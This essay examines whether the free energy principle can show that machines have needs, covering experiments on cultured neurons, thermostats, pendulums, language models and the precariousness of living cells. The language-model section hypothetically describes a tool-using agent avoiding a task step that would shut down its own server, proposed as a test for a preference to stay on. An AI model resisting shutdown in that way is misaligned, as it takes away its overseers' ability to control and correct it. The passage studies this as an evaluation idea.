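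A defender can admit that the free energy principle is true by definition without admitting that it is useless. Pythagoras's theorem follows from the axioms of geometry, so no measurement could refute it, yet surveyors use it all the time. A claim can also be impossible to refute without being true by definition. No search could refute "Somewhere there is a dog that can talk", because the dog might be somewhere nobody has looked. Nor does wide scope make a principle useless. Newton's law of gravitation covers everything with mass, and it still explains particular orbits because it rules out most other orbits.

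### A principle and not a hypothesis

Friston largely accepts that no observation could refute the principle. He and his colleagues call it a general description of things "that are defined in a particular way", not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They add that it may be falsifiable insofar as it is meant to apply to a specific class of real systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* likewise treats it as a formal structure without empirical content of its own, which scientists can develop into a method and apply with more or less success. On this view, the principle, like calculus, is neither true nor false of a particular kind of animal.

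Defenders usually compare the principle with least action in physics. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* rejects the comparison because physicists who use least action also claim that real bodies move in ways that minimise an action, which could have turned out to be false. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws, is a closer match. It shows, for example, that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time, but it doesn't establish whether they do. Similarly, the free energy principle links the motion of a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket to a motion that lowers free energy, but it doesn't establish whether a dog is such a system.

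Observation can help with that open question. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the critique of expected free energy, argues that if brains turned out to lack a steady state or a Markov blanket, much of the literature would be mistaken even though the mathematics was sound. Since no ageing animal meets these conditions exactly, he thinks the important question is whether the results still hold when the conditions are met only approximately. Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit by treating the planet as a single point, but nobody knows whether the free energy principle works as well under approximation.

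*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) raises a related difficulty. Researchers choose a different generative model, approximation and neural implementation for each application. This is fine if they can check those choices in each case, but when an experiment contradicts their prediction, they can always blame the choices and keep the principle.

### Evolution and just-so stories

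Hohwy answers the complaint that the principle fits everything by comparing it with natural selection. With enough ingenuity, one can describe any trait as an aid to fitness. As a hoax, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran once invented an evolutionary explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers reportedly took it seriously. Nobody rejects evolution because of such stories, since biologists have detailed evidence for many other evolutionary explanations. Hohwy thinks "just-so stories" are likewise no reason to reject the free energy principle, though he concedes that it has far less evidence than evolution.

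To tell a just-so story about the brain, a researcher starts with a behaviour and then posits whatever prior would produce it. Hohwy proposes accepting a prior only when there is independent evidence for it. Experiments on perception suggest, for example, that people expect light to come from above, objects to move fairly slowly, and other people to be looking at them. If a researcher uses one of these priors to explain a new illusion, the evidence for the prior doesn't depend on that illusion.

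This advice would also rule out many claims about need, because people often infer a machine's preference from the behaviour they want it to explain. The comparison with evolution is weaker because natural selection depends on facts that could have been otherwise: offspring have to resemble their parents, and inherited differences have to affect how many offspring survive. If the free energy principle follows from the definition of a thing, it depends only on the facts that decide whether a system fits that definition.

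Hohwy names findings that he thinks would refute the principle. One is that the signals descending through the brain's hierarchy carry no estimates of precision. But the principle is supposed to cover bacteria too, and they have no such hierarchy, so this finding would refute a theory of the brain and not the general principle. Another is a creature that stays within a limited set of states without doing anything to stay there, though Hohwy notes that a rock already does this. He considers restricting the principle to creatures that keep moving among their expected states, which would exclude the rock by changing what the principle covers.

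### Judging a principle by its models

Millidge thinks that refutation is the wrong test. Least action can't be refuted outright either, because for any law of motion one can presumably find a quantity that the motion minimises. To show that some such principles can still be better than others, he invents the Principle of Prime Action, under which bodies always move so that their action is a prime number. One could make this fit any motion too. But least action yields short, tidy equations for simple cases such as a particle in empty space, and Millidge suspects that prime action would not, though he hasn't done the mathematics.

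He suggests measuring the difference with the Solomonoff prior, which gives lower probability to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to express them. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a description 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so researchers could compare only the shortest ones they had found.

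The idea is still useful for claims about goals. Saying that the dog at the shut kitchen door wants to get in, along with a few facts about houses, describes its behavior more briefly than giving a separate rule for each thing it tries. If a machine only ever makes one response, adding a goal makes the description longer.

Millidge would also judge a principle by the discoveries it leads to. The principle of least action unified classical mechanics and carried over into quantum theory, but he thinks it is probably too early to tell what the free energy principle will contribute. Maxwell Ramstead, who has helped to develop the free energy principle, grants in his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin, a critic, warns more bluntly in *Making life & mind as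 clear as possible, but not clearer* that "seeking to understand everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice".

### Descriptions and explanations

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that the principle owes much of its appeal to an ambiguity. On one reading, it redescribes any system that keeps itself going, so it may well state a condition of existing, but it reveals nothing important about how brains work. On the other, it means that organisms stay alive *by* minimising free energy. That would reveal a great deal about brains, but it isn't a condition of existing, because an organism might stay alive in some other way. Williams concludes that no single reading both states a condition of existing and reveals something important about brains. The "smart" agent that Mann and colleagues simulated illustrates the problem, since it survived by following a rule with one comparison.

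The same choice applies to premise 5. A drive would have to be part of how a system persists, but the earlier premises only redescribe the fact that it persists.

Colombo and Wright, whose critique Sánchez-Cañizares reports and partly rejects, doubt that one principle can replace the many theories scientists now use. Their main example is brain cells that release dopamine. One theory connects the activity of these cells with pleasure, another with wanting, and a third with the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Colombo and Wright argue that these theories don't reduce to a single one, and that prior beliefs can't simply replace concepts such as reward and value. They would rather researchers developed competing explanations of particular problems.

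Sánchez-Cañizares replies that a failure to unify theories so far is a reason to look for better models. Biologists didn't give up evolution when some transitional forms were hard to explain. This is a fair defence of the ambition to unify, but a unification that nobody has yet achieved can't support a conclusion about what machines need. He gives more weight to another objection that Colombo and Wright discuss, that the formalism suits settled phases of life but can't deal with processes like death. This is a serious limitation for a theory of need, because what a dog needs depends largely on what would kill it.

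### Byrnes and a reply

Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), agrees that the principle is logically like Noether's theorem but says it is far less useful. He argues that a physicist who avoided the theorem would end up proving it again while solving ordinary problems. He has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

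He also suggests checking any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by imagining the simplest thing that regulates itself and holds together but doesn't behave that way. Elsewhere he applies this check to learning, arguing that an organism in perfectly uniform surroundings could survive without being able to learn about them. The check also works against premise 5, because a device could regulate its temperature by a fixed rule for years without having the goal of holding together.

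Byrnes's best-known example is a quiz about what happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats must agree before the heater comes on, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour. People who think of the thermostat as a feedback system can answer easily. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as predicting a constant temperature, and making that prediction come true, would struggle. He also objects to using "prediction" for both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer. He argues that perception and action need different learning algorithms, because a learner can observe what a failed forecast should have been but not which action would have worked in place of a failed one.

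According to *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, general frameworks are most valuable when nobody knows how a system works inside. Engineers' intuitions about feedback suit machines they designed, but are less reliable for brains and for AI systems that learn their behaviour through training. Byrnes had described a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots as a reinforcement learner. The reply treats the choice of algorithm as an empirical question, settled by which one better predicts the lizard's behaviour. The reply recommends active inference partly because active inference includes a common form of reinforcement learning as a special case. But where the two coincide, no observation of the lizard could favour either.

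On the point that matters most for need, the reply also concedes that active inference is a theory of agency that the free energy principle merely inspired, and that the principle isn't expected to explain where an agent's preferences come from.

### The robot that walks off a table

Researchers can nearly always find a prior (a set of starting beliefs) that fits a behaviour because of a result in statistics called the complete class theorem. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* states that for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some priors make the behaviour optimal. Under the usual form of the theorem, though, no beliefs can justify a choice if another would turn out better whatever the world was like.

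Suppose a delivery robot walks off a table. Falling has a penalty of 100 units, stopping has a penalty of 1 for the delay, and walking on has no penalty if the table continues. If the robot assigns probability p to an edge ahead, walking on has an expected penalty of 100p, so it is the better choice whenever p is below 0.01. A modeller can therefore attribute a strong dislike of falling to the robot and still call its walk optimal, by adding a belief that the table almost certainly continues.

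Active inference allows another adjustment, because it represents preferences as probabilities too. Suppose the robot knows exactly where the edge is, and the modeller gives it a preference of 0.9 for falling and 0.1 for staying on the table. Walking then has an expected free energy of 0.105 and stopping 2.303, so walking off is again the better choice. If the robot stops at the edge the next day, the modeller can account for that by swapping the two numbers. The adjustment works even in the exceptional case where walking carries a penalty of 2 units on a table that continues. No value of p would justify walking in that case, but a preference for falling still would.

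The robot may also have no beliefs about edges and no preferences about falling, only motors that run until someone switches them off. The fall is consistent with a robot that wants to be safe, one that wants to fall and one that wants nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the robot has any particular preference.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* further concludes that one can't tell from outside whether such a description fits what happens inside a system, because its internal states are hidden unless an invasive study breaches the blanket. The robot's owner can do this by reading its code. Observing more behaviour would also help, provided the modeller keeps the preferences fixed. Given a better edge sensor, a robot that dislikes falling should stop, while one that wants to fall should keep going. If someone puts a barrier along the edge, a robot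 that wants to fall should look for another edge, while one with no preference should keep pushing against the barrier.

### Neurons that play Pong

Theories built on the principle can make claims specific enough to be proven false. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) calls active inference falsifiable for this reason, but notes that some researchers doubt whether its predictions differ enough from those of other theories. Two experiments with living neurons illustrate both points.

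Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of neurons to a simulated game of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They named the system DishBrain. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the work, reports that each culture had about a million cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the culture received a tenth of a second of regular stimulation. After a miss, it received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free energy principle that the neurons would act to avoid unpredictable input, and so learn to hit the ball.

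They compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen in 399 sessions. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human neurons, and in the later period both kinds of culture outperformed every control. The controls were dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The human cultures began worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement only made up that deficit.

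In a further 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what followed a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation, some received no stimulation until the ball restarted, and for others the ball bounced and play went on. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved. The theory predicted this, but the conditions differed in more than predictability. No culture received four seconds of *regular* stimulation after a miss, so prolonged stimulation might have changed the neurons' connections for a reason other than its unpredictability. One could also treat the unpredictable stimulation as a punishment and explain the result by reinforcement learning.

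A second measurement fits the theory less well. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they had predicted, this entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation, but it was higher still after silence. If it measures what the neurons learn to avoid, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues caution that the entropy of a culture's activity needn't match that of its input.

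None of this tests a drive to persist, because nutrients in the dish keep a culture alive whether it hits the ball or misses. Kagan and colleagues also tried living cells that weren't neurons. These persisted too but showed no learning, so the improvement seems to depend on something about neurons and not on persistence alone. The "sentience" in the title means only responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes.

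### Neurons that separate two sources

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, made a more exact prediction. They grew neurons from rat embryos over a grid of 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The problem is like telling two speakers apart when every microphone picks up both voices. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other.

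To predict this learning, Isomura and colleagues fitted a simple network model to the neurons' activity and found that the quantity its equations reduce has the same form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. They estimated the model's starting values from the first 10 sessions and then calculated, without further data, how the connections should change over the next 90. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%. The model also predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session.

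In the model, a neuron's firing threshold acts as a prior for how often a source is on. The sources were actually on half the time. When Isomura and colleagues changed the prior to 0.8 or 0.2 in simulations, learning got worse. It also got worse in cultured neurons when they used the drug bicuculline to make the neurons more excitable or diazepam to make them less excitable.

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such experiments, calls this the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform variational inference. Isomura and colleagues say that fitting a generative model to the neurons would not have been enough, because the principle can arguably describe any biological data. Predicting later sessions was a better test because the predictions could have been wrong.

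The test still has limits. Every session repeated the same sequence of stimuli, so the predictions concerned further learning from familiar input. Isomura and colleagues also estimated the connection strengths through the network model instead of measuring them directly, so the match in responses is stronger evidence than the match in connections. Most importantly, the network's cost function and its free energy are the same function, so a neuroscientist could have derived the same learning rule and made the same predictions without mentioning beliefs. The success is evidence that the neurons follow the rule, but it can't show that the reason they follow it is that everything that persists must minimise free energy. The neurons also couldn't affect the stimuli they received, so the experiment involved no action and no preferences about outcomes.

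### Testing "this machine needs X"

Isomura and colleagues fixed their model before they looked at the later sessions. Someone who claims that a machine needs something would have to do the same. For example, a researcher might propose that a warehouse robot that returns to its charging dock every four hours prefers to keep its battery above 20%. The researcher would have to write down the strength of this preference, using the robot's code or earlier trials as evidence, and could not revise it afterwards.

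The proposal must also be tested against a rival model, such as one in which the robot follows a timetable and has no preference about its battery. On an ordinary day both models predict the same behaviour, so the researcher loads the robot with heavy parcels that will drain the battery in two hours. Suppose the preference model gives an early return a probability of 0.9 and the timetable model gives it 0.1. If the robot comes back early in eight trials out of ten, that result is about 530,000 times more probable under the preference model. If it comes back early in only two, the result is more probable under the timetable model by the same factor. A researcher who could choose a new preference after each trial would learn nothing from the ten trials, because the model would fit perfectly whatever the robot did.

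Coming back early would be evidence that the robot seeks charge, but not that it needs charge. To test for need, the researcher has to predict a failure, for example that without charge the robot will stop within three hours and nothing else will restart it. If it is still working the next day without charge, the claim is false. Both tests are needed because a robot may never seek the oil its bearings need, or may seek a signal it could do without. A robot that passed both tests would depend on charge and act to get it, but so would one programmed to look after its battery purely for its owner's convenience.

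## Pendulums, thermostats and language models as test cases

Long before Friston, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby treated an organism's survival as a kind of stability. Di Paolo (2006) explains this view in lecture slides on "essential variables", the physiological variables most closely linked to survival, such as body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake. An organism survives while these stay within viable limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep them there, so an adaptive system is by this definition a stable one.

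Ashby took most of the examples in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from biology, but his example of the hanging pendulum shows that stability isn't confined to living things. He thought a tendency to stability would mean little in an inert system but would amount to self-preservation in something as active and complex as a brain. The free energy principle also covers pendulums, so its defenders also need to explain how a brain's stability differs from a pendulum's.

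### Clocks that infer each other

If two pendulum clocks hang from a beam that can move slightly, each pendulum's swing shifts the beam, which nudges the other pendulum, and in time the two swing in step. *The Markov blankets of life* treats the beam as the Markov blanket between them. If someone clamps the beam, the pendulums no longer fall into step.

When the pendulums do swing in step, we can work out the state of one from the other. This means they have high mutual information, and the paper concludes that each pendulum is inferring the other. It calls this *mere active inference*, and says that it is using "sensory" and "active" very broadly, for a pendulum's velocity and position. But mutual information is symmetrical. A thermometer carries exactly as much information about the weather as the weather does about the thermometer, so this measure alone can't identify which of two things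 is doing the inferring.

### A governor with beliefs

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two metal balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the rising arms close the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without internal representation.

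Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless gave the governor a generative model:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, which serves as the governor's observation, and x is the hidden engine state that produces this angle. The terms z and w are noise. According to the model, x returns to an angle ψ₀ at a rate set by α.

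Minimising free energy then moves the governor's "belief" about x to a weighted average of the observed angle and ψ₀, while action reduces the gap between the observed angle and the belief. If both kinds of noise are equally strong, ψ₀ has a weight of α²/(1 + α²). Suppose the arms are 5 degrees above ψ₀. If α is 10, the belief stays within 0.05 degrees of ψ₀, which leaves a gap of 4.95 degrees for action to close. If α is 0.1, the belief moves almost all the way to the observed angle, which leaves almost no gap.

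Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large. The engine's speed then changes in proportion to the gap between ψ and ψ₀, falling when the arms are too high and rising when they are too low. The standard physics of the governor leads to the same equation.

However, ψ₀ is only the angle at which the forces balance. In the standard physics, cos ψ₀ = G/k, where G is the load on the engine and k is a constant that relates the arms to the engine's torque. If the load rises from 0.5k to 0.6k, ψ₀ falls from 60 degrees to about 53, and the engine settles at a speed about 9% lower. A mill owner would call this imperfect regulation, whereas active inference would say that the governor now expects a lower angle.

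Baltieri and colleagues warn against taking their description too literally, since one could just as well call the engine the agent and the governor its environment. They conclude that the generative model is a description for an observer, and that a theory which fits virtually any system may explain little about cognition.

### Three responses to the pendulum

These cases create a dilemma for premise 5. If fitting the free energy description is enough for having needs, pendulums and governors have needs. If it isn't, the claim that a system has needs must depend on some further condition.

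One response is to accept that the principle applies this widely. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents the principle as an explanation of why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is no useful distinction between real and as-if cognition. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* also treats the difference as one of degree, and attributes a weak, even trivial, kind of sentience to a thermostat. It makes no claims about the minds of "inert" things, which have no active states, because nothing they did could reveal an inference to an observer.

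This view is consistent, but it lets very simple systems count as having needs. If a pendulum needs to swing in step, then learning that a machine has needs gives nobody a reason to care about the machine. We would still have to ask which needs matter to the thing that has them, which was the original question about intrinsic need.

Others treat talk of inference as a modelling device, as Baltieri and colleagues do for the governor. This avoids attributing needs to pendulums, but it also means the description can't establish a dog's needs, so the evidence for those would have to come from physiology and behaviour. Kiverstein and colleagues reject this reading of the principle because they want its models to represent agency as a real property of how some systems are organised.

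*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a position between these two. It distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its engine, but the governor has no model that it uses. A brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors is better described as having a model. The paper suggests accepting that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

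The governor fails this test, since its "beliefs" don't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the physics alone. A computer that forecasts the weather passes, because knowing its model of the atmosphere helps us predict what it will forecast tomorrow. But the computer doesn't need anything from the weather. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether a machine represents something, not whether it needs anything.

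The third response is that only some of the systems that fit the principle have needs. There are two main proposals for what these systems have in common.

### Choosing among futures

*The Markov blankets of life* attributes autonomy only to systems capable of *adaptive active inference*, which means choosing plans by their expected free energy. Ordinary pendulums can't do this. The paper suggests that adaptive pendulums that could jump from beam to beam would search for beams whose tiny movements indicated that another pendulum was hanging there.

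The paper says that pendulums are enslaved by the here and now, because what they do next depends only on their present state. What a chess computer does next also depends only on its present state, which includes the plans stored in its memory. The computer differs from a pendulum in that its present state includes predictions about the future. This is a real difference, but only in how a system controls what it does.

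The paper's riverbank example shows why the ability to choose among futures isn't enough for need. A creature that has never been in water comes to a river. Going in would resolve its uncertainty about what water is like, so it goes in and drowns. Over generations, natural selection gives its kind a prior belief that they don't belong in water, and they learn to keep their distance. Yet the creature that drowned could already choose among futures. It needed to stay out because it couldn't swim, and it had this need before any of its kind expected to stay out.

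The reverse case is the sea squirt, which swims when young until it finds a place to attach itself, then digests its own brain. The paper cites this as a case of adaptive active inference giving way to mere active inference. But even if the attached sea squirt no longer chooses anything, it will die without food, so choosing among futures doesn't seem necessary for need.

This kind of planning doesn't seem sufficient either. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies it to mechanical systems. Its models, which run on the software library pymdp, infer a hidden state from the observations so far, project that belief forward and evaluate future actions. If an engineer connected such a planner to a pendulum, the pendulum would move from mere to adaptive active inference, but it would have no more to lose than before.

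Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that they never meant adaptive active inference to create needs by itself. They offer it as a way to model agency and trace an organism's needs to its organisation and history. They also acknowledge that in most active inference models, someone specifies the possible actions in advance. This reply is fair, but it accepts the second half of the dilemma, because the needs then come from the organism's organisation and history.

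### Systems that infer their own actions

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* makes the other proposal, which concerns "strange" things, whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses. An action is therefore hidden from the internal states, like any other hidden cause of sensation, so one can describe those states as encoding a belief about what the thing itself is doing.

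The paper gives the example of a fish that an observer sees hunting for food. In the fish's own model, it may simply be moving through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. It expects this to happen, and its movements make the expectation true. In a simulation of handwriting, the agent likewise expects its finger to be drawn to one location after another. Its joints exert whatever forces will make its sensations match that expectation, and the finger traces something like a row of letters.

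This is an interesting account of how a system might come to represent itself as acting, but whether a system meets the condition depends on its wiring. Suppose a robot arm's controller can detect the arm's position only through a camera. If an engineer adds a cable that sends data on the motors' movements directly to the controller, the arm no longer meets the condition, but it depends on electricity and oil just as much as before.

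A thermostat also seems to meet the wiring condition, since its heater affects its switch only by warming the air around the sensor. The paper also requires that random fluctuations be negligible and that the internal states encode a belief about both the actions and the outside world. It separates simple systems from richer ones by how far ahead they look, though it is "deliberately vague" about the timescale. Systems that look further ahead can prepare for disturbances rather than only react to them. The National Grid's control centre does this whenever it forecasts a surge, but that doesn't settle whether the centre has needs of its own.

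### Five systems compared

The two proposals classify familiar systems as follows. The last column also shows roughly which systems fall apart when their own activity stops.

| System | Chooses among predicted futures | Detects its actions only through its senses | Falls apart if its own activity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | Has no clear actions | No |
| Thermostat | No | Usually | No |
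| Bacterium | Disputed | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learner | Only if it plans | Depends on the design | No |
| Language model | In some agents | Depends on the chosen blanket | No |

The bacterium is the hardest case for the first proposal. Kiverstein and colleagues treat its swimming towards food as adaptive, and they cite a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an agent learned to swim this way by minimising expected free energy. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* gives such swimming as an example of a largely reflexive response. A bacterium can swim this way just by keeping going while the concentration of food rises and otherwise turning in a random direction. The simulation therefore shows that planning could produce the behaviour, but it isn't evidence that real bacteria plan. If they don't, the first proposal implies that bacteria have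 no needs, even though they have to eat.

Reinforcement learners raise the opposite problem. One kind stores a value for each action and takes the highest-valued one. Another simulates the results of its actions before choosing. Only the second chooses among predicted futures, but a delivery robot would depend on its battery equally under either kind. Both proposals distinguish kinds of control, but neither identifies the systems for which failure would be a loss.

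### Language models

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training usually reduces the average surprisal of the text, so the comparison with active inference is natural.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit the active inference framework except that they lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. They thought developers might soon close this loop. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argued in *Generating meaning* that the generative AI of the time was passive compared with organisms, whose models have to control the interactions that keep them alive.

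Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, asks why people keep treating chatbots as agents even when they believe chatbots have no inner life. She hypothesizes that throughout human evolution only living, vulnerable beings that maintained themselves could converse fluently, so the brain still treats fluent conversation as a sign of such a being. She predicts that people's responses will depend on how a system communicates, whatever they believe about it. Her hypothesis is about users, and she assumes that current chatbots lack self-maintenance, vulnerability and continuity over time. If she is right, a chatbot's statement that it needs to keep running would seem more convincing than it should.

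"Language model" can refer to several different things, and premise 1 applies to each of them differently.

The **stored weights** are the numbers that training produced. They can persist unchanged on a disk for years, as the text of a book does, and if one copy is lost, another works just as well. But while nobody is running them, they receive no input and do nothing, so there is no behaviour to describe as inference.

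A running session does have inputs and outputs. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. If we count this text as internal, the model isn't "strange", because its actions affect its internal states directly, but the same model may be "strange" if we count the text as sensory.

The main thing that persists during a language model session is the text. An operator can stop the model in the middle of a sentence, save the text, and continue on another computer a month later. Nothing has to happen in the meantime to preserve the session. The text also keeps getting longer, so the session as a whole doesn't return to earlier states the way a dog's temperature does.

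Low surprisal also does not favour keeping a session going. Suppose a user writes that they have everything they wanted, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to saying goodbye and stopping, and 0.05 to starting a new topic. Stopping has a surprisal of 0.05 nats and carrying on has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. The most probable action ends the session, so a session that follows the model's predictions need not tend to preserve itself.

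A **tool-using agent** is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, change files and read the results. This connection supplies much of the loop that Kulveit and colleagues found missing. Such an agent may also compare plans before acting, and it can keep notes that outlast a session. It is therefore a better candidate than a chatbot for both adaptive active inference and continuity over time.

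But it is less clear what the agent is. Its operator could keep the notes and replace the weights with those of a newer model, or keep the weights and erase the notes. The free energy principle doesn't determine which part would have the needs, because the modeller again chooses the blanket.

An agent with a week-long task might still act to keep its server running, because it can't finish the task if the server stops. To test whether it also values staying on apart from the task, a researcher could give it a job whose last step is to shut down that server. An agent that cares only about the task should complete that step. If it repeatedly avoided the step, and the researcher had ruled out confusion and conflicting instructions, that would be evidence that it prefers to stay on. The preference would still be a represented one, which training or a line in the agent's instructions could have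 produced, and being switched off would not harm the server.

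## Precariousness: existing only by acting

The parts of a living cell break down without energy, whereas a server can be switched off without harm because its parts stay intact. Kathryn Nave argues that this difference explains why organisms have needs and today's machines have none. She set out the argument in her 2022 thesis and developed it in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (MIT Press, 2025). She disputes the idea that a living system survives by keeping to its most likely pattern of activity because, in her view, a thing can keep to such a pattern without having any stake in it, and an organism can abandon its pattern and live.

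### The control centre and the cell

The National Grid's control centre is a hard case for Nave because it depends on the electricity it regulates. Nave quotes the engineer Guy Walker, who called it "in some respects closer to an organism than a machine".

Her answer is that the control centre's activities depend on each other, because regulation requires current and a steady current requires regulation. In a cell, the parts also depend on activity for their *existence*, a condition philosophers call precariousness. The enzymes that run a cell's chemistry and the membrane that holds them together are always breaking down, and the cell uses that same chemistry to replace them. In a mammalian cell that isn't dividing, proteins last around two days. The human body replaces about 0.2% of its cellular mass every day. The control centre would still be intact after a month without power, but a dog's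 cells would die within a month without food or oxygen.

A machine such as a car can also have its parts replaced and remain the same machine, but unlike a cell, it can exist without these replacements. Collecting its own energy doesn't make a machine precarious either. Nave gives the example of a solar panel that turns to follow the sun. Everything it does serves to gather energy, but it is still a solar panel after a foggy day because it doesn't use that energy to hold itself together.

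This leads to her main argument against stability as a source of need. Two pendulum clocks that have run down are perfectly stable, and their surprisal is as low as it can get. The beam between them stays intact after they stop. A dog that came to rest this completely would normally be dead. If things with nothing at stake can be perfectly stable, stability can't be what makes survival matter to the dog. One can still describe the living dog as minimising free energy, but that description leaves out the work the dog must do to stay stable.

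Nave finds the same omission in Friston's claim that a candle flame has no Markov blanket because gas keeps streaming off it. Cell membranes also lose and replace their material. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes. A defender can reply that a model should track roles instead of molecules. It could include the glucose concentrations inside and outside the cell and the state of the channels between them. A molecule that crosses the membrane would then change a value in the model but not its structure. Nave accepts that such a model is often useful, but it would treat a membrane that the cell has to keep rebuilding in the same way as one made of durable plastic.

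### From Jonas to closure of constraints

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar argument against cybernetics in 1953. He wrote that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but for an organism "to be going is its very existence". He described an organism's relation to matter as "needful freedom". A dog is free of any particular matter, since it can replace its molecules, but it needs a continual supply of new ones.

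In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living cells as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of reactions that makes the components which carry out those reactions. At first they rejected any talk of purpose and treated a cell as a system that keeps its own organisation constant. Defenders of the free energy principle have used this early view to connect the principle to autopoiesis. But Varela changed his mind. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, he drew on Jonas to argue that organisms have purposes of their own because they are always at risk of dying. Nave belongs to the *enactive* tradition, which grew out of Varela's work and explains the mind through an organism's activity in its surroundings.

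Theorists in this tradition agree that an organism involves some kind of closure, or circle of dependence, but they define it in different ways. The simplest version is *operational closure*, in which the results of a system's operations remain within the system. Varela borrowed the idea from algebra, where the whole numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another. This condition is easy to meet, since a thermostat meets it by heating a room and then responding to the room's temperature, and a computer meets it by reading what it has just written to its own memory.

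In 2014, Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson defined an autonomous system more strictly, as a network of processes that each enable at least one other, depend on at least one other, and would run down without the network's support. Nave thinks this definition is still too general to separate organisms from machines. The control centre seems to satisfy it, because regulation and the supply of current enable each other and both eventually stop if either fails.

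She prefers *closure of constraints*, which the theorists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up while the process runs. A pipe constrains the flow of water, for example, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction but is still there afterwards. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its production or upkeep, and at least one other depends on it.

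In a very simple hypothetical cell, an enzyme makes the fats for the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the ingredients for making more of the enzyme. Both the enzyme and the membrane decay. If the enzyme stops working, the membrane eventually breaks, and if the membrane breaks, the cell can't make any more enzyme. These two constraints are closed. The control centre's wires and transistors also channel a flow of energy, but they aren't closed because that flow doesn't rebuild them.

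Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological*, use this idea to explain how a biological system can have a purpose. They argue that an organism's activity helps determine the conditions for its own existence, which is not true of every circular process. The water cycle is circular, but rain doesn't produce the sunlight that drives it. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized*, Nave suggests that closure of constraints may also be fundamental to understanding brains and minds.

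### A bacterium with a new gene

Nave's other main example is meant to count against premise 1, that what persists stays in characteristic states. The gut bacterium *E. coli* usually lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, it activates genes that let it digest lactose instead. A model with only one diet would miss this change, but a modeller can easily include both diets and the switch between them.

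The harder case is how *E. coli* came to have those genes. Bacteria can pass each other small rings of DNA, and one hypothesis is that *E. coli* acquired one of the three genes in its lactose system from outside. Suppose that an early bacterium had the other two genes, picked up the third, and began to digest lactose. A model based on everything its kind had done before would give digesting lactose a probability of zero, and therefore infinite surprisal. Infinite surprisal meant death in Mann and colleagues' simulation, but this bacterium is still alive, and it needs glucose less than before because it has gained a second source of food.

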